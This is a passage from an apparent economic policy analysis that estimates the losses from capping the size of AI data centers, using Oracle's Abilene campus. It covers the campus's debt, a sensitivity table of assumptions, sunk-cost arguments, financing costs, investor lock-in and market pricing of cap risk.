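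If the rent stopped, the lenders' loss would depend on how the owners had structured their debt. A $2.3 billion construction loan provided 68 percent of the funding for the first two buildings. Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* describes a second loan of $7.1 billion, about 61 percent of the funding for the other six. (Sacra, which researches private companies, gives a similar debt total, $9.6 billion.) We apply those percentages to Epoch AI's figures for construction costs and assume that the owners have repaid nothing.

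Closing the oldest buildings would shut down everything that secures the first loan. We estimate that its lenders would be owed about $1.7 billion, against halls worth $0.4 billion. The second loan would be safe, because four of its six buildings would stay open and be worth enough to cover the debt. If both loans were secured on the whole campus, the lenders would lose only $0.5 billion and the owners $3.4 billion. The first group of lenders might therefore try to block the closure of the oldest buildings, although that choice saves Oracle the most on chips.

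The third column reflects a change in how Oracle pays for hardware. Oracle (2026) told investors in June that customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts. It gave no figure for Abilene, so the half in the table is only an illustration. If OpenAI had prepaid and could not get a refund, it would bear part of the loss on the chips.

OpenAI could also suffer a large loss that would not appear in an inventory of Abilene. Cape Fear Advisors puts the annual price per megawatt at about $40 million for contracts of three to six months, and at an average of $13.45 million for one company's five-year contracts. If OpenAI had been paying the five-year price and had to replace 412 megawatts for six months at the short-term price, it would spend $5.5 billion more. Most of that extra spending would be a gain to the owners of other sites.

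### Which assumptions matter most

In the next table, we change one assumption at a time and keep the others at their central values. We added a row for the share of chips that move because it affects the estimate more than most of the other assumptions do.

| Assumption | Central value | Range tested | Total loss (billions) | Spread (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of halls | Dark, midpoint salvage | Let in full after a year, or dark with low salvage | $4.5 to $8.2 | $3.8 |
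| Share of chips that move | Half | All or none | $5.9 to $9.6 | $3.7 |
| Discount on chips sold | 60 percent | 30 to 90 percent | $6.4 to $9.0 | $2.6 |
| Notice | None | Up to two years | $5.9 to $7.7 | $1.8 |
| Months to redeploy | 6 | 2 to 16 | $7.4 to $8.6 | $1.2 |
| Chip life | 5 years | 3 to 7 years | $7.7 | under $0.1 |

The assumed chip life affects the estimate least, although investors argue about it most. A longer life raises the chips' book value, which increases the loss on those Oracle sells, but it also means that chips waiting to be moved lose less value each month. At Abilene these two effects almost cancel out, partly because the chips are so new. If every chip had to stay idle, they would no longer cancel out, and assuming a seven-year life instead of a three-year life would add $1.8 billion to the stranded investment.

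Reuse of the halls comes first, but the lowest figure in that row applies only if the law counts AI equipment alone or treats the closed halls as a separate site.

The order depends on the ranges. With five years' notice and no replacement chips, the loss would fall to about $3.0 billion, which would put notice at the top. The delay in moving chips would also rank higher if we measured it by lost revenue instead of depreciation. At $13.45 million a year per megawatt, each month that the moved chips sit idle would cost $231 million in revenue, compared with $89 million in depreciation. The longest delay in the table, 16 months, would apply if the chips had to wait for a new hall. It is the time from clearing land to opening the first Abilene building.

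An error in the purchase price would change the estimate moderately. Using Epoch AI's November 2025 rate of $44 billion per gigawatt would raise the central estimate to $8.9 billion.

The wording of the law affects the result more than any of these changes does. Estimates for the three versions of the cap differ by up to $13 billion, even though each version applies to the same four buildings on the same day.

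### Checking someone else's estimate

- Find out what the cap limits and what the owner may still do with the equipment above the limit. A single figure that covers every version of a cap is not much use.
- Check that the power and the cost per gigawatt both refer to IT power, or both to facility power.
- Look for the date of valuation, and check that the figures allow for the equipment's age on that date.
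- Confirm that chips and buildings have separate lives, and that each batch of chips has its own starting date.
- Ask where the displaced chips would go, who has space for them and how long the move would take.
- Compare the value without the cap with actual contracts or rents, especially if the estimate relies on book value.
- Search for double counting, especially of rent, debt and guarantees.
- Deduct what another buyer would pay for unused power.
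- Remove halls that nobody has built and chips bought after the announcement.
- Add up the losses assigned to each party. They should equal the total.
- Change the two or three weakest assumptions and see whether the conclusion survives.

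## How much weight sunk investment should carry

The half of Abilene that the cap would close cost about $15.6 billion, and the central estimate is that the cap would destroy $7.7 billion of value there. A legislator has to decide how much each figure should count against the cap. On the standard economic argument, the $15.6 billion should count for nothing, because the owners have spent it whether or not the cap passes.

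People often reason differently. In 1981 Senator Denton argued that stopping work on the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway after spending $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) uses his speech as an example of a common error. In one of the paper's experiments, students imagined running a company that was developing a plane when a rival brought out a better one. When the project was 90 percent complete, 41 of 48 students chose to spend the last $1 million, but when the company had spent nothing yet, 10 of 60 chose to spend the same sum.

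The rule has exceptions. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that taking past spending into account can be rational, because that spending carries information, affects reputations and uses up limited money and time. For example, an owner that has borrowed all it can to build one campus may be unable to pay for a replacement. Informed buyers who spent $38 billion on a gigawatt campus also probably expected it to earn more than that, though they may have been wrong.

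### What the argument leaves out

A cap also stops equipment from doing useful work in the future, and that loss does depend on the decision to cap. Stranded value measured by future earnings therefore counts against a cap.

The lost work can be worth more than the lost capital. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts ordinary rent at about $12 billion a year per gigawatt and estimates that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn more than $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt by selling access to their models. SpaceX's contracts fall in between, at about $50 billion a year per gigawatt for Anthropic and $74 billion for Alphabet. These figures are based on monthly payments of $1.25 billion and $920 million, and on capacity estimates of 300 and 150 megawatts from a post on the forum LessWrong, *The warring states period frontier labs edition*.

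The table compares these prices with the model campus, which cost $38 billion per gigawatt. After two years the campus has a book value of $26.4 billion, and its chips have three years left on a five-year schedule.

| What customers pay for | Payments per gigawatt per year | Time for payments to reach $38 billion | Three years of payments, discounted at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at ordinary rent | $12 billion | A little over three years | $30 billion |
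| Chips under SpaceX's contracts | $50 billion to $74 billion | Six to nine months | $124 billion to $183 billion |
| Use of the most advanced models | More than $100 billion | Under five months | More than $249 billion |

Even at ordinary rent, three years of payments exceed the book value. The rows are prices for the same computing at different points between the chip owner and the final customer, so adding them would count it more than once. The highest figure comes from a simulation, and it has to cover the cost of developing the models as well as the chips. SpaceX's prices reflect a shortage that may not last.

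Society also loses the computing that the idle chips would have done, unless it is done elsewhere. If all the chips from the closed half of Abilene stood idle for six months and then ran at other sites, the lost computing would be worth about $2.5 billion at ordinary rent, or $10.3 billion at the price Anthropic pays SpaceX. The higher figure exceeds the $7.7 billion central estimate. The two losses overlap, because the central estimate already includes the value that some of the chips lose while idle.

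### Why the same limit costs more after construction

A ban imposed before a campus is built saves the construction cost, but a later ban saves only the running costs, about $0.7 billion a year per gigawatt. The next table shows what a ban would cost the owner in each case. It assumes that the chips earn rent for five years, starting at $12 billion a year, that the halls are worth $9 billion after those five years, and that a closed campus has no salvage value.

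| Rent after opening | Ban before construction | Closure on opening day |
|---|---|---|
| Stays level | $10 billion | $48 billion |
| Falls 18 percent a year | Nothing, since the campus would have lost $2 billion | $36 billion |

The best economic case for setting a limit early is that an early ban would free $38 billion for other uses, which is the difference between the two columns. Because that money could be used elsewhere, the case does not depend on the sunk-cost error. Projects already under way would add at least $70 billion a year to the investment above a 1,000-megawatt limit, so the difference applies to a growing sum.

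The opposing argument is that the threat of a cap deters useful investment even if no cap comes. Fortune (2026) quotes David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, who thinks the American government's reactive style of regulation has a "chilling effect" on AI research. A threat deters less building when the expected profit is higher. With level rent, a developer would still expect to gain from building if it thought the chance of closure on opening day was below about 22 percent. If SpaceX could charge $50 billion a year for five years, the chance would have to exceed 80 percent to deter it. A vague threat would therefore mainly stop projects that were barely worth building, including some that a clearly written cap would have allowed.

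### Fairness to owners who built lawfully

Abilene's owners broke no rule by building a large campus, and many people would think it unfair to make them bear the whole cost of a change in the law. Compensating them can address that unfairness, but it does not settle whether the cap is worthwhile, because the same amount of computing is lost whoever pays.

Payment does not always reflect a just claim, either, because governments sometimes pay to pass a law that would otherwise fail. Britain's Parliament, for example, compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery (Colgan, Green and Hale, *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, 2021).

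The owners' claim also depends on what they could have foreseen. Linthicum argues that anyone betting on the AI companies should have expected government intervention. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Senator Sanders had proposed giving a public fund a 50% stake in the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed an excise tax on data centers. Neither proposal was a facility cap, but someone who bought chips that summer had more warning than the developer that broke ground at Abilene in May 2024.

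People other than the owners also have claims. In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If insurers could not cover the losses, the public would bear part of the harm, so a government that compensates owners for a cap should also consider who would compensate the public if there were no cap.

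### Higher financing costs

If a government caps one campus after its owners have built it, investors may demand a higher return on the next. The extra return would be roughly:

Extra yearly return = yearly chance of a cap × share of value lost

A 2 percent yearly chance of losing half the investment would add one percentage point to the annual return investors require. On a $38 billion campus, that is $380 million a year, or about 3 percent of ordinary rent. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) forecasts more than $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029. An extra percentage point on that debt would cost borrowers $70 billion a year, more than the estimated direct loss from halving the five largest campuses.

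Part of that $70 billion would compensate lenders for a risk they had taken on, so society's loss would be smaller, consisting mainly of the useful projects that the higher rate stopped. A government can limit the damage by defining narrowly which sites the cap covers and by compensating owners, as Germany and Spain did when they closed power plants. Investors in smaller sites, or in railways and hospitals, would then have less reason to expect the same treatment. The cost would be much higher if they concluded from the cap that permits now offered little protection.

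### Financial contagion

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *When it all comes crashing down* cites Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, who estimates that an AI crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and $15 trillion belonging to foreign investors.

Those figures are for a collapse of the whole market, which is a poor model for a facility cap. Halving the five largest known sites would cost up to about $46 billion, or 0.13 percent of Gopinath's total, and customers would still want the computing. But investors might treat the first cap as a sign of more to come and sell everything connected with AI. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, says the deals behind the boom involve structures that "nobody fully understands until things blow up", so we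 can't rule out a reaction much larger than the direct loss.

That uncertainty is a good reason to phase in a cap and to find out beforehand who holds the debt. It is a weaker reason to delay the decision, because the debt is growing.

### How owners resist

Large investments also create groups with a reason to protect them. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) argues that industrial countries became locked into fossil fuels because technologies and institutions reinforced each other as they developed. Companies reinvested their profits in the technology they already knew. Lenders preferred borrowers with collateral and a record of repaying. Engineers, unions and suppliers came to depend on the same system and lobbied for it. The American campaign for road building, for example, included makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks as well as motorists.

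AI campuses have some of the same features, since hyperscalers pay for chips largely out of their own earnings and utilities are building plants to supply the campuses. But chips need replacing every few years, so a campus's halls and power supply are most likely to create lasting lock-in. Unruh considers lock-in persistent but not permanent, although Unruh (2002) argues that escaping it may take outside forces.

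Colgan and colleagues describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. The contest becomes "existential" when an owner could entirely lose something of central importance. Owners who can't sell or convert an asset without a large loss have the most reason to resist. The five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year lobbying against climate policies.

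Oracle would probably oppose a cap at Abilene less if the chips could still be used elsewhere than if everything were idled. A whole town can also depend on a threatened asset. In Bełchatów, a Polish coal town of 60,000, the company that runs the mine and power plants employs 8,000 people, and most other residents rely on it indirectly.

The theory is less successful at predicting who will support limits. Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) observe that ski resorts, insurers and coastal states have mostly not campaigned for climate policy, despite what they stand to lose from climate change. Owners of small computing sites, who would gain from a cap on large ones, might likewise do little to support it.

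Owners' resistance affects whether a cap can pass and survive the next election, but it should not also count as a cost to society. If it did, owners could make any rule look worse by fighting it harder. Lobbying does use money and time, but the amounts are small compared with the value of a gigawatt campus.

Owners can also exploit the sunk-cost error. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who wanted to start new plants before opponents noticed. He expected nobody would stop the industry once there were "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Spain abandoned reactors that were nearly ready to run, which suggests he was too confident.

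### What companies, investors and campaigners say

AI companies disagree about limits, and the size of their investments does not fully explain why. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call for slower AI development at a San Francisco conference where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for running "as fast as you can". Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report. Huang's position fits Nvidia's interest in selling chips for new campuses.

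Amodei's position is harder to explain by money alone, because a slowdown that reduced sales could hurt Anthropic badly. The company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but its customers can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out most of the slowdown unless the whole industry takes part. A rule that also bound Anthropic's rivals would at least protect its competitive position.

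Other arguments about investment concern the future, even when they seem to be about the past. One is the Louisiana commissioner's hope that Hyperion would bring jobs to a poor region. Ron Hetrick, a labor economist quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wants the boom to end soon because "we have starved everything to feed one mouth". Closing a finished campus would not return the money spent building it to the industries he thinks have gone short, so his argument supports limiting new construction much more than closing halls that already run.

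Some proposals from advocates of a pause would spare much of the existing investment. Both Sanders's moratorium bill and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let large data centers stay open, though the treaty would strictly limit training.

### Whether markets already price a cap

If investors expected a cap before the law passed, share and bond prices would already reflect part of the loss, so the drop in prices when it passed would understate the full loss. An estimate that used those earlier prices as the value without a cap would also be too low.

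Prospectuses show which risks companies thought worth mentioning. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the newest from a large user of these campuses. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing and includes possible nationalization among the political risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning of "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's views on safety. SpaceX's prospectus mentions "evolving industry and regulatory standards" in a list of general challenges for its AI business.

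Such broad warnings do not show whether investors expect a limit on the size of a site. Companies also have reason to list risks they consider remote, because disclosure makes it harder for shareholders to sue them later. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, analyst Harrison Rolfes says he does not see regulation as a hurdle in itself and considers computing and energy the biggest obstacles.

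Share prices offer a more direct test. On 14 September 2026, after AI executives called for a slowdown, the Nasdaq fell 147 points (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). Nvidia lost more than 3 percent, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). Investors seem to have expected chip sales to fall and the hyperscalers to save money on new campuses. If they had expected the government to idle existing halls, the hyperscalers' shares would more likely have fallen. But this was one day's trading, and the executives had not proposed a facility cap.

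SpaceX's high rents could include a charge for the risk of a cap, because customers who can leave on 90 days' notice would shift most of that risk to SpaceX. A simpler explanation, from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, is that SpaceX can deliver large amounts of computing within three to five months when almost nobody else can.

The price of the Hyperion bonds gives a rough upper limit on how likely investors think it is that a cap will happen and Meta's guarantee will fail. Outsiders have to rely on the price because companies usually show the offering documents for privately sold bonds only to potential buyers. The bonds cost 1.2 percentage points a year more than Meta's ordinary borrowing. In the earlier example, a one-gigawatt cap would cost bondholders $12 billion of their $27 billion, or 44 percent, if the guarantee failed. If the whole premium were compensation for that risk, it would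 imply a yearly chance of about 2.7 percent. The true figure should be lower, because buyers also want to be paid for holding complex bonds that are hard to sell. If they trust the guarantee to cover a cap, the premium doesn't show how likely they think a cap is.
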